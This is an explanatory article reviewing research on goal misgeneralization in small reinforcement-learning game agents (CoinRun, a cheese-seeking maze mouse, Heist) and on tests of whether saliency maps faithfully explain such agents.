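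An agent's tendency to go right could show up in a saliency map if the correct direction varied between levels. If some levels ran from right to left and an arrow on the screen gave the direction, the actor would have to use the arrow, and its map could highlight it. The map would then show how the agent determines which way to go. In CoinRun the direction never changes, so the network doesn't need to get it from the screen.

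### Why the earlier critic responded to a coin

Hilton and colleagues' results for their critic seem to conflict with all of these findings. The critic's coin detector usually raised its value estimate, and so did the false coin. In Langosco and colleagues' comparison, real coins made no significant difference.

Hilton and colleagues trained their agent for ten times as many steps as the other agent, with a different network. They also used the original game rather than the Procgen version, which lacks the squares that show the agent's speed. More training might have led the critic to use the coin as an extra clue, but neither agent trained on levels where the coin was away from the end.

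jbkjr and Langosco ran a check that narrows this down. They put Hilton and colleagues' published network into the game with moved coins, and it behaved just like their own agent. It ignored the coin, unless it ran into it by accident, and went right. So a critic that responded favourably to the coin had been sitting beside an actor that ran past it.

They also repeated the attribution on levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer had any positive attribution. When they grouped the network's channels again on these levels, no single group detected coins, but several responded to coins mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They called these results somewhat inconclusive, but suggested that how the network detects coins depends on the surroundings.

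Measurement could therefore account for much of the disagreement. Hilton and colleagues measured the coin's effect on ordinary levels, where it stands next to the wall, and even their false coin was next to a wall. A critic could treat a coin beside a wall as a slightly better sign than a wall alone, and take no notice of a coin anywhere else:

V = 0.5 + 0.4w + 0.03cw

For this critic, a coin at the end of the level raises the forecast by 3 percentage points, and a coin in the middle adds nothing. An effect that small would also be easy to miss in an average. Suppose the 950 images split evenly into eight groups, with and without a coin at each of four stages, and forecasts within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points. The 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 2.5 points, so a 3-point effect would be barely detectable. These figures are made up,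 but they show that the two findings need not conflict.

Jacob Hilton raised another problem in a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post. The network had trained on the original game, but the levels with moved coins came from the Procgen version. The missing speed squares and other differences might have disrupted the network, so the coin's position may not be the only reason the coin lost its attribution.

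He suggested keeping the groups of channels found on ordinary levels and measuring their attribution on levels with moved coins, where the coin might still raise the predicted value but too weakly for the method to give it its own group. One could also check whether the coin group responds less to a moved coin, or responds as before but has less effect on the predicted value. The first result would mean that the network has trouble recognising the coin. Only the second fits the description of an agent that sees the coin and doesn't care about it.

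I think dependence on the surroundings is the most likely explanation, because it accounts for both sets of results without assuming that the two critics learned very different things. A test in the original game with only the coin moved would settle the question. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published such a test, or a repeat of the value comparison or the permeable wall experiment.

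### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have focused on predicting and preventing goal misgeneralization, and on measuring it by behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training methods on levels where the intended goal and a proxy goal require different behaviour. To tell a wrong goal from incompetence, the researchers also score each agent on the proxy goal, which they never use in training. An agent that fails at the intended goal but does well at the proxy has kept its abilities. For CoinRun, the proxy score would be how often the agent reaches the end of the level, which can be measured without a saliency map.

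Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict the learned goal from an agent's training history. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, most of them in two stages with a different goal object in each. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. They fitted a single score for each object to some of the pairs, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though they had never had to choose between two objects during training.

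Some features had more influence than others, and shape generally mattered more than colour. If the second goal shared a feature with the first, the agents learned to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young relate this to earlier findings that a dominant feature can suppress the learning of others. They base their predictive model partly on theories of how animals learn associations.

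The same mechanism could explain why a CoinRun critic gives the coin so little weight. Suppose the critic's forecast at the end of a level is the weight on the wall plus the weight on the coin, and the correct forecast is 1. After each level, both weights rise in proportion to the remaining error. If the wall's weight rises nine times as fast, because the wall is larger or easier to detect, the weights settle at 0.9 and 0.1. The error is then 0, so training on more levels doesn't change them. If the critic starts to detect the coin only after the wall's weight has reached 1, the coin gets no weight.

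This would also explain why placing the coin randomly in a few levels helps so much. When the agent reaches the wall in those levels and the predicted reward doesn't come, the prediction error returns and the weights start to change again. However, Brown and Young's evidence comes from behaviour in mazes and concerns choices between objects. They did not test whether a direction can crowd out an object in the same way, as seems to have happened in the CoinRun actor.

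## A maze agent trained to find cheese in one corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in Maze, another Procgen game, in which a mouse gets its only reward by reaching a piece of cheese. It is easier to tell two goals apart in a maze than in a platform level, because the routes to the cheese and to some other place split at a particular square, and one can record which way the mouse turns there. Other researchers later studied one of these agents by changing its network's activations while it ran.

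### The corner, the gem and the line

The ordinary game puts the cheese at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues, following an idea from AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, kept the cheese in the upper right corner throughout training. When they later placed it at random, the mouse ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region in that corner, varying the region's size. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, since going to the corner no longer reliably earns the reward once the cheese can be several squares away. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* rebuilt the corner maze in 2025, with level edits that put the cheese anywhere with probability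 α and in the corner otherwise. A small α makes a few levels very informative about the goal, instead of making many levels slightly informative as a wider region does.

In a second experiment, the mouse was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze, so location did not predict the reward. In the test, the maze contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem instead. The mouse went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. It also occasionally got stuck in a corner. Colour influenced its choice more than shape did, although shape generally mattered more for Brown and Young's agents. If the designers had wanted the mouse to collect yellow things, this would have been correct generalisation.

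The low resolution of the image may explain part of the result. The agent sees 64 by 64 pixels and the largest mazes are 25 squares wide, so an object in them is about two and a half pixels across. At that size, a line and a gem may look almost the same apart from their colour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the same choice in 5-by-5 mazes that fill the image, where the agent can see the shapes. It also measures capability, because even an agent that moves at random usually reaches an object in such a small maze before time runs out. A trained agent takes 4 steps on average to reach one, compared with 96 for a random agent.

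### Which way the mouse turns

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese placed anywhere in the top-right 5-by-5 squares. The network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory, and it sees the whole maze at every step. Unlike the agents trained with the cheese exactly in the corner, it often went for cheese in other parts of the maze.

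They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had both cheese outside the training region and a decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In the rest, it often went to the corner, but in some it reached neither.

They fitted logistic regressions to find out what the choice depended on. Each regression turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability that the mouse gets the cheese. The table shows the share of outcomes that each one predicted correctly.

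| Measurements used | Correct |
|---|---|
| None (always predict cheese) | 71.4% |
| Steps from cheese to corner | 73.2% |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | 75.4% |
| Straight line from decision square to cheese | 76.1% |
| Straight line from cheese to corner | 77.3% |
| The last three together | 82.4% |

Cheese near the corner or near the decision square was more likely to attract the mouse. Using three distances reduced wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the mouse draws its moves at random from the actor's probabilities.

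Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered accuracy the most, to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. In one maze, the mouse went four squares out of its way to reach cheese near the corner, but in another, where the cheese was farther from the corner, it did not make a two-square detour.

The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is the most theoretically interesting and the least certain. A mouse that only discounts later rewards should be affected by the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance, since it can't walk through walls. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, had proposed looking for a straight-line effect before it began. He was testing shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent several drives ("shards"), each triggered by situations like those in which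 it earned reward.

However, the two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so their weights are as hard to separate as those of the coin and the wall in CoinRun. Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner, in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023), report that leaving out the straight-line distance made no difference in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Mini and colleagues also repeated the regression on 13 networks trained with corner regions of different sizes. The weight on the straight-line distance was zero in three networks and positive in one, while the weights on the other two distances were negative in all 13.

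Each extra step gives the mouse another chance to wander off, so it would reach distant cheese less often even if it always set out towards the cheese. Grietzer and Turner therefore edited some mazes by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. This reliably made the mouse less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

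About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid over the image. When the researchers moved the cheese in a maze editor, the positive activations in 11 of the channels moved with it.

Such channels might also carry other information, like the position of nearby walls. To test this, Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze but replaced the 11 channels with their values from a second maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it isn't, the mouse should act as if the cheese were at its location in the second maze.

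Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location. The contrast was much weaker when averaged over all squares in 30 mazes. Action probabilities changed by 1.26% with the cheese in a different place and 0.88% with it in the same place. For 11 random channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. An average over all squares can hide a large effect at the few where the mouse has to choose.

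The researchers then tried to make the network respond to cheese that wasn't there. They set a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to +5.5 at a chosen position and let the rest of the network run as usual. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Hilton and colleagues' weight edits in CoinRun had the opposite effect, making an agent miss something that was there.

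To measure the effect, the researchers took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest route to the target:

P = [π(a₁|s₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · … · π(aₜ|sₜ)]^(1/t)

In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, P averaged 0.647 with channel 55 edited and 0.695 with all 11 channels edited. These averages are not success rates, since a mouse that took the right step with probability 0.695 each time would walk a ten-step route without a mistake only 2.6% of the time, though it could still arrive after a mistake.

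In the comments on an earlier forum post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, one of the researchers guessed that attempts to send the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes succeeded about 50% of the time, and attempts to send it to the bottom right 14% of the time. He said that he hadn't run the statistics. In the measured results, too, targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach.

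Real cheese placed at the target attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues take this to mean that the network has other ways of tracking cheese, just as Hilton and colleagues' network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The edits may also imitate the natural signal imperfectly.

A commenter on the earlier post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the cheese is. Turner replied that changing the agent's representation of the cheese's location is one way of changing what it seeks, and that any motivation will turn out to consist of simple operations like this one. Encoding the cheese's location seems the more natural description of channel 55 alone, but the edit still provides evidence about the goal. If the mouse had used the cheese only as a landmark for finding the corner, a false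 cheese location should have confused its navigation instead of drawing it to a new place.

### Subtracting the cheese vector

The researchers also tried to remove the pull of the cheese. They ran the network twice with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese in the maze and once without, and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector at every step as the mouse moved:

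A′ = A(cheese, mouse here) − [A(cheese, mouse at start) − A(no cheese, mouse at start)]

At the starting square, the terms with cheese cancel, so the network computes exactly what it would if there were no cheese. At any other square, the mouse's position has changed, so this result isn't guaranteed.

In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector substantially lowered the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size made the policy somewhat incoherent, so the result wasn't due to general damage. Adding the cheese vector had no effect. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place.

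Grietzer suggested that subtraction stops the network from detecting cheese at that location, while addition gives it information about cheese it has already detected. In many mazes, the edited mouse behaved just as it did when the researchers removed the cheese, though in a few it didn't. The edit is therefore close to object masking, but done halfway through the network instead of on the image. It confirms that the cheese influences the mouse, but deleting the cheese from the image would show that too.

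The researchers made a second vector, the corner vector, by comparing a maze with a version whose reachable top-right point was higher up. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced the effects of both changes.

### A signal for "up"

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a separate project on the same network, examined the last convolutional layer, which is closer to the network's choice of move. It compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the way to the cheese was up from the mouse in one and to the right in the other. The total activation of channel 121 was much higher when the way to the cheese was up, and this also held in rotated versions of the mazes.

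The next sample consisted of 25-by-25 mazes with the mouse on the decision square and a total above 30 in channel 121. The cheese was in the training region in 1,000 of them and elsewhere in another 1,000.

| | Cheese in training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse goes up, towards the cheese | 99.5% | 34.7% |
| Mouse goes up, towards the corner | 0.2% | 60.4% |
| Mouse doesn't go up, cheese is up | 0% | 4.4% |
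| Mouse doesn't go up, corner is up | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The mouse goes up in at least about 95% of cases in both columns. A high total leads to the same move inside and outside the training conditions, but it reliably indicates the way to the cheese only under the training conditions. Channel 73 has almost the same pattern for moving right. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, as the author says, because decision squares in the training-like mazes are closer to both the cheese and the corner.

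To test whether the channel causes the move, the author set it to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so it rarely needs to go up. With the channel at zero, the mouse found the cheese in 52% of these mazes, up from 40%. This is good evidence that channel 121 pushes the mouse upwards, but not that it carries a goal of reaching the corner used in training, because weakening any tendency to go up should help when the cheese is at the bottom.

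A saliency map could not highlight "move right" in the CoinRun agent because no pixels corresponded to it. In the maze agent, the author compared activations between two mazes and found a channel inside the network that pushes the agent in a particular direction. Other channels push in other directions, and the author hypothesizes that the final layers add up these pushes, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner.

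### Does the mouse have one goal?

The mouse's behaviour alone rules out the two simplest answers, that it wants only cheese or that it wants only the corner. It passes up the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes, despite finding it reliably in training, and turns off its route to the corner to get the cheese in the rest. The behavioural statistics also give the best account of when it goes for the cheese and when it goes for the corner, which neither the cheese vector nor the channel edits could have provided.

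The edits showed that activity in one channel is enough to attract the mouse when there is no cheese on the screen, and that moves towards the cheese and towards the corner can depend on the same "up" signal. Nobody could discover this shared signal just by watching the mouse, because a mouse with separate signals for the two destinations could move in the same way.

Mini and colleagues illustrated this work with pictures of activations and of the mouse's probable moves at each square, not with saliency maps over pixels. A saliency map would add less here than either of those. Suppose that the cheese raises the probability of turning towards it from 5% to 30% in one maze, and from 70% to 95% in another. Masking the cheese changes the probability by 25 percentage points in both mazes, and changes the logits equally too. The two maps would be equally bright over the cheese, but the mouse would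 usually leave the cheese in the first maze and take it in the second. A map would also give little evidence that the mouse was heading for the corner, because the corner has no object to mask and the walls affect routes to every destination. It could still show a researcher who knew nothing about the game that the cheese affects the mouse's decisions.

The earlier post concludes that the network hasn't learned a single, misgeneralized goal. In the comments, one of the researchers adds that "go to the top-right 5-by-5 region" wouldn't have maximised reward in training, because the mouse would still have had to find the cheese there. The network seems to have learned to go towards the corner from far away and towards the cheese when the cheese is close, a combination that worked in training.

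One could still describe this as a single goal that values both the cheese and the corner. The simplest version gives each a fixed value and discounts for time. It doesn't fit, because the cheese's straight-line distance from the corner shouldn't matter to a mouse with that goal. Grietzer and Turner describe another version that might fit, in which the mouse gains something at every step for being near the corner and a fixed amount for the cheese, discounts later gains, and doesn't know that eating the cheese ends the episode. They doubt that this version would predict the data well, but say it deserves a fair test.

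The claim that the agent has one goal is therefore false if a goal has to be a single object or place, but it could still be true if a goal can be any simple formula for what the mouse values. The evidence here covers only the actor, and the CoinRun agent's critic had a different proxy from its actor. A commenter on Grietzer and Turner's post predicted that more capable networks would be easier to describe as simply seeking the cheese.

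### An agent with four targets

*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, extends this work to Heist, a Procgen game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opens the matching locks and reaches a gem. The author trained a network with five convolutional layers and placed the agent in a cross-shaped maze without locks, where it could go straight to the gem. It took the blue key first 93% of the time.

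Langosco and colleagues had found a similar preference for keys in a modified Heist, where only opening chests earned reward. They trained an agent in levels with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect every one, although half were useless. Occasionally it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

In the Cape Town network, the same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, at different strengths, so none was dedicated to one object the way the mouse's cheese channels were. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer made the agent go for the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way around the maze with its activations changed this way.

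The author attributes this to strongly negative activations over the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. As the agent collects each item, the activations around it rise towards zero, so adding a constant may make the start of an episode resemble a later stage. The author acknowledges that this doesn't explain why subtracting a constant leads to the red key. A more direct test held the activations in three arms of the cross at zero, which is within their normal range, and the agent always went to the remaining arm.

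Sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of mostly inactive features, did not separate the items either, so the network apparently didn't just have separate but overlapping signals for each key. A researcher looking for a "gem channel" like channel 55 could have found none and wrongly concluded that the network didn't represent the gem. The thesis covers one game and one small network, mostly at a single point in training, so it is unclear whether agents with several targets usually have shared channels.

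## Saliency claims tested in Breakout and Amidar

Mini and colleagues could check what attracted their mouse by moving the cheese and editing the network. Most researchers who interpreted saliency maps of game-playing agents ran no such check. Atrey and colleagues surveyed how researchers had used the maps as evidence, then tested three typical interpretations by changing the state of the game.

### Forty-six claims

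Of 90 examined papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map, 11 used a map as evidence for a claim about an agent. These papers made 46 such claims in all.

| Kind of map | Claims | Explain the agent's behaviour | Have further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blurred patch | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object masking | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

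All 46 claims rested on the assumption that a bright area showed what the agent was focusing on. Only three came with further experimental evidence, and two of those were by Annasamy and Sycara. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent didn't collect it. Their Space Invaders agent preferred to shoot from the far left, which worked against a triangular formation of ships. When they inverted the triangle, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the ships.

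Rupprecht and colleagues made the third claim. They generated images that maximised a Seaquest agent's value for each action. Whatever the action, many of the images showed the submarine low on oxygen, so they suspected that the agent hadn't learned to surface for air. When they ran the agent, they found that it died mainly from suffocation.

The figure of three tested claims in 46 depends heavily on a few papers. Seventeen of the claims come from a 2018 paper by Yang, Bai, Zhang and Torr. The three tested claims come from two of the 11 papers, so testing was more common by paper than by claim, but still uncommon.

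Atrey and colleagues also object that some claims can't be refuted, such as Zahavy and colleagues' claim that a Seaquest agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. This objection seems too strict. The claim is vague, but someone who can edit the game could test it by replacing a diver with an enemy in the same place. If the agent takes divers for enemies, its actions and value estimates should stay about the same.

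### Changing the game instead of the picture

To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a template:

{objects X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

In Breakout, for example, X could be the bricks, R the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and B moving the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel.

They also recommend testing the claim by changing the game state, the variables that record where everything is. The game then draws the new image itself, so the agent sees a frame that the game can produce. Blurring or masking the image, which they call a distortion, leaves those variables unchanged.

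A change of state is "semantics-preserving" if the concept in the claim still applies afterward. For example, mirroring a wall of bricks preserves the concept of a tunnel through it. A "fat-hand" change also alters the concept, often by accident, which makes the result hard to interpret. The same change can be semantics-preserving for one claim and fat-hand for another. Moving an enemy preserves the concept "enemy" but can destroy "nearby enemy".

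The researchers ran their tests in Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which the experimenter can set every variable. They trained actor-critic agents without memory on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player must travel along every passage while avoiding enemies. They then made three kinds of saliency map for the same altered game states, using gradients, blurred patches and object masking.

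### A tunnel in another place

The Breakout test started from a frame in which the saliency map was bright over a tunnel, as in the maps Greydanus and colleagues had described as showing a "tunneling mode". If the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the map should stay about equally bright over the tunnel when the tunnel moves.

Atrey and colleagues mirrored the brick wall, first alone and then together with the ball and paddle. They also slid the bricks sideways by various distances, with the ball and paddle either in their original places or at the far left. The saliency didn't follow the tunnel. It weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, and mirroring the whole scene did not mirror the saliency map. They conclude that the tunnel and the saliency seemed connected because both depended on location.

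This is good evidence that the network doesn't treat all tunnels alike. The agent may still aim at a tunnel in the usual place, and in one caption the researchers make only the narrower claim that the hypothesis fails for some tunnels. They measured only saliency and don't report whether the agent hit the ball towards the moved tunnel, so they left B, the behaviour in their hypothesis, untested.

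### A false score

In saliency maps for Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the agent's own character. Atrey and colleagues suggested that the agent might associate a rising score with reward, or use the score to look up its next move, since the game is deterministic. They tested whether the agent used the score to follow similar paths from game to game.

They altered the score in four ways and recorded the reward and the saliency of the score over 1,000 time steps, averaged over 50 runs. They then correlated the change in reward from normal play with the change in saliency.

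| Displayed score | Correlation, object masking | Correlation, blurred patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Random number from 1 to 200, changed every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 | −0.09 |

The false scores reduced the reward by differing amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal course. The strongest correlation in the table was 0.274, so changes in saliency account for at most about 7.5% of the variation in the change in reward. The correlations for gradient maps were similar, between 0.261 and 0.286.

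The paper's text says that the object-masking correlations were insignificant for all but one of the alterations, but the p-values in its appendix are below 0.001 for three of the four, all except the fixed score. Significance means little here, though, because successive time steps of a game are not independent. The researchers also set saliency to zero and held the reward at its last value after the agent died, which could create some correlation by itself. The sizes of the correlations are more informative, and they are small.

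### Near and distant enemies

While watching the Amidar maps, the researchers thought enemies looked brighter when they were close to the agent. They hypothesised that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies so it could avoid them.

The researchers first recorded the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames of one episode. Then they moved salient enemies closer to the agent or farther away and measured saliency again. A negative correlation in the table means that closer enemies tended to be more salient.

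| Enemy | Object masking, ordinary play | Object masking, enemy moved | Blurred patch, ordinary play | Blurred patch, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030. The reported p-value of 0.35 matches −0.030 over 1,000 frames, whereas −0.298 would give a p-value very close to zero.

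Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency and distance are not correlated, but their figures show a weak correlation in the blurred-patch maps of ordinary play. All five enemies were somewhat brighter when close, so the impression from watching had some basis. Distance accounted for only 4% to 10% of the variation in saliency.

When the researchers moved the enemies, most of the correlation disappeared. This suggests that much of it was caused by something else that varies with distance in ordinary play, such as the agent's position in the maze. But judging by the p-values, four of the enemies had only about 100 to 150 measurements each here, which would probably be enough to detect a true correlation of −0.3 but could easily miss one of −0.1. Enemy 1, which was salient more often and so had more measurements, was still slightly brighter when closer (p = 0.01).

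As in Breakout, the researchers didn't measure the behaviour in the hypothesis, which here was avoiding enemies.

### Whether the maps were wrong

One reply to the tunnel test is that the saliency map was accurate. If the network has no general concept of a tunnel and responds only to gaps in a certain part of the wall, a correct saliency map should change when the gap moves. Atrey and colleagues reason that because a trained network is fixed, the saliency of a concept should stay similar as long as the concept is preserved, but that follows only if the network has the concept.

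The reply is convincing for Breakout. An ordinary game network isn't built to treat the left and right sides of the screen alike, and it won't learn to if tunnels usually open in one place during training. Langosco and colleagues' mouse had likewise learned to go to a corner instead of to the cheese. On this view, the test refuted the researcher's generalisation from one frame to all tunnels, and the maps of the altered frames exposed the mistake.

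It may also explain the result of the enemy test. If the agent took little notice of how far away enemies were, weak correlations would be expected. But if it steers away from near enemies more than from distant ones, the maps missed something that matters to its behaviour. The paper does not count how often the agent turns away from enemies at different distances, which would decide between these explanations.

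The reply fails for the score test, where the behaviour changed but the saliency hardly did. Suppose an agent at a junction turns left when the score is 40 and right when it is 50, and is undecided when the score is covered. Covering the score then has an equally large effect at either value. If someone changes the 40 to 50, the agent wrongly turns right, but the score is as bright in the saliency map as before.

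The map in this example is still accurate, because the agent does depend on the score. The Amidar map was accurate in the same sense. False scores made the agent play worse, so the score must have affected its actions and not only its critic's forecasts. But the map didn't show how the agent used the score or what it would do when the score was wrong. A map could highlight the score whether the agent seeks points or uses the score to keep its place in a memorised route.

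"Exploratory, not explanatory" is therefore sound advice for using saliency maps, though the three tests don't show that the maps misdescribe the networks. In Amidar, the map led the researchers to a dependence they hadn't expected, and an experiment confirmed it. The score test best supports "not explanatory", because agents with nearly identical saliency behaved differently.

Huber and colleagues raise a related objection to Atrey and colleagues' method. When a hypothesis drawn from a saliency map fails, the method can't show whether the map was faulty or the researcher misread it. The method also takes a lot of human effort. Researchers can check whether the maps are faulty by testing the technique that generates them.

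### Maps of networks with random weights

A saliency map of a trained network should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random ones. They worked down from the output layer until the whole network was random, making a new map at each stage. They also randomised single layers, leaving the others intact. If the map of a randomised network looks like the original, the method can't reveal much about what the network learned.

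Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the network's layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, failed, as did a method that combines it with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even when every layer was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

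As soon as the top layers were randomised, the signed attributions from integrated gradients no longer correlated with the originals, but a bird in the photograph was still recognisable in the map. The method multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the object's shape can appear in the map whatever the weights are. This is a good reason to keep the signs of the attributions, as Hilton and colleagues did for their CoinRun critic.

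In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels. These networks had memorised the labels and did no better than guessing on new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. The guided backpropagation and integrated gradients maps also changed, but they still covered the objects plausibly enough that someone judging by eye could have accepted them.

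Huber and colleagues ran the weight test on deep Q-networks that played Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They randomised the layers, starting from the output layer, and used five perturbation methods to make maps of 1,000 states per game. They believed this was the first such test of several perturbation methods on any kind of network. They measured how similar the maps were in pixel ranking, local structure and edges.

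| Method | Networks | Did randomising the weights change the map? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | classifiers | yes |
| Guided backpropagation | classifiers | hardly |
| Integrated gradients | classifiers | signs yes, visible shapes much less |
| Black squares | Atari agents | yes |
| RISE (many random masks) | Atari agents | yes |
| SARFA | Atari agents | yes |
| LIME (covers regions of similar colour) | Atari agents | yes, except for edges |
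| Blurred patch, all actions | Atari agents | little when only the output layer was random |
| Blurred patch, chosen action | Atari agents | yes |

LIME's exception is probably harmless. It divides each frame into the same regions whatever the weights are, so the borders between regions stay put.

The weak result for blurred patches matters more because it concerns the formula Greydanus and colleagues used for their actor maps. Huber and colleagues found that replacing the blur with black made little difference, but measuring only the change in the chosen action's value, instead of adding up the squared changes for all actions, made the map depend much more on the output layer. They think the original formula measures a general disturbance of the outputs.

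A short calculation shows how this could happen. If the output layer computes z = Wh from hidden features h, blurring a patch changes the outputs by WΔh. For m actions and independent random weights with mean 0 and variance σ², the average saliency is

½E‖WΔh‖² = ½mσ²‖Δh‖²

On average, the map of the randomised network shows how much each patch disturbs the hidden features, which the lower layers determine. If the trained output layer gives a similar pattern, randomising it changes the map little. A patch's effect on a single action depends on that action's weights and can be positive, negative or close to zero.

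A critic has only one output, so nothing is added up across actions and this problem shouldn't arise in the same form. Huber and colleagues couldn't test this because their agents had no separate critic.

### What passing the test establishes

The weight test can mislead. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's results depend on the images used. It used tasks in which each image contained several objects but only one determined the label. The maps of trained networks highlighted the object that determined the label and clearly differed from those of random networks, even with guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test.

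Researchers have continued to use the test on new methods for image networks. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shuffled the weights of a network that compares images, then checked maps of what made a picture of a bee similar to or different from one of a fly. The maps lost their structure after the first layer was shuffled, with a correlation with the original maps of 0.09 when shuffling started at the top layer and 0.30 when it started at the bottom. The paper counts this as a pass, although shuffling one particular layer by itself left a correlation of 0.92.

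*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier, and the maps from one of its own new methods, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, barely changed. The paper attributes this to values growing out of control as they pass back through layers with no negative weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) also includes the top-down version of the test. No new weight-randomisation test on a reinforcement learning agent seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, although Beylier and colleagues do something similar by tracking an agent's maps on fixed frames from before training to the end.

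*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. Plain gradients pass them, for example, but gave 0 to both the coin and the wall in the toy critic.

Huber and colleagues therefore also tested whether the brightest pixels in a saliency map are the most important. They covered the whole frame with black or random noise, then uncovered about 1.2% of the pixels at a time, brightest first, and measured how quickly the network's output recovered. They used the action-value to represent how good the state was, and the action-value minus the average over all actions to represent the choice of action. The table gives the average scores for Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better.

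| Map | State value, black | State value, noise | Choice of action, black | Choice of action, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Black squares gave the best map of the state value when the hidden pixels were replaced with black, and one version of LIME came close with a score of 2.83. But black squares did worse than a random map when the hidden pixels were replaced with noise. Grey squares did the opposite. The scores varied widely from state to state, but the reversal also occurred in Frostbite and Space Invaders. A perturbation map therefore ranks pixels by how the network reacts to one way of hiding them, and the ranking may not hold for another.

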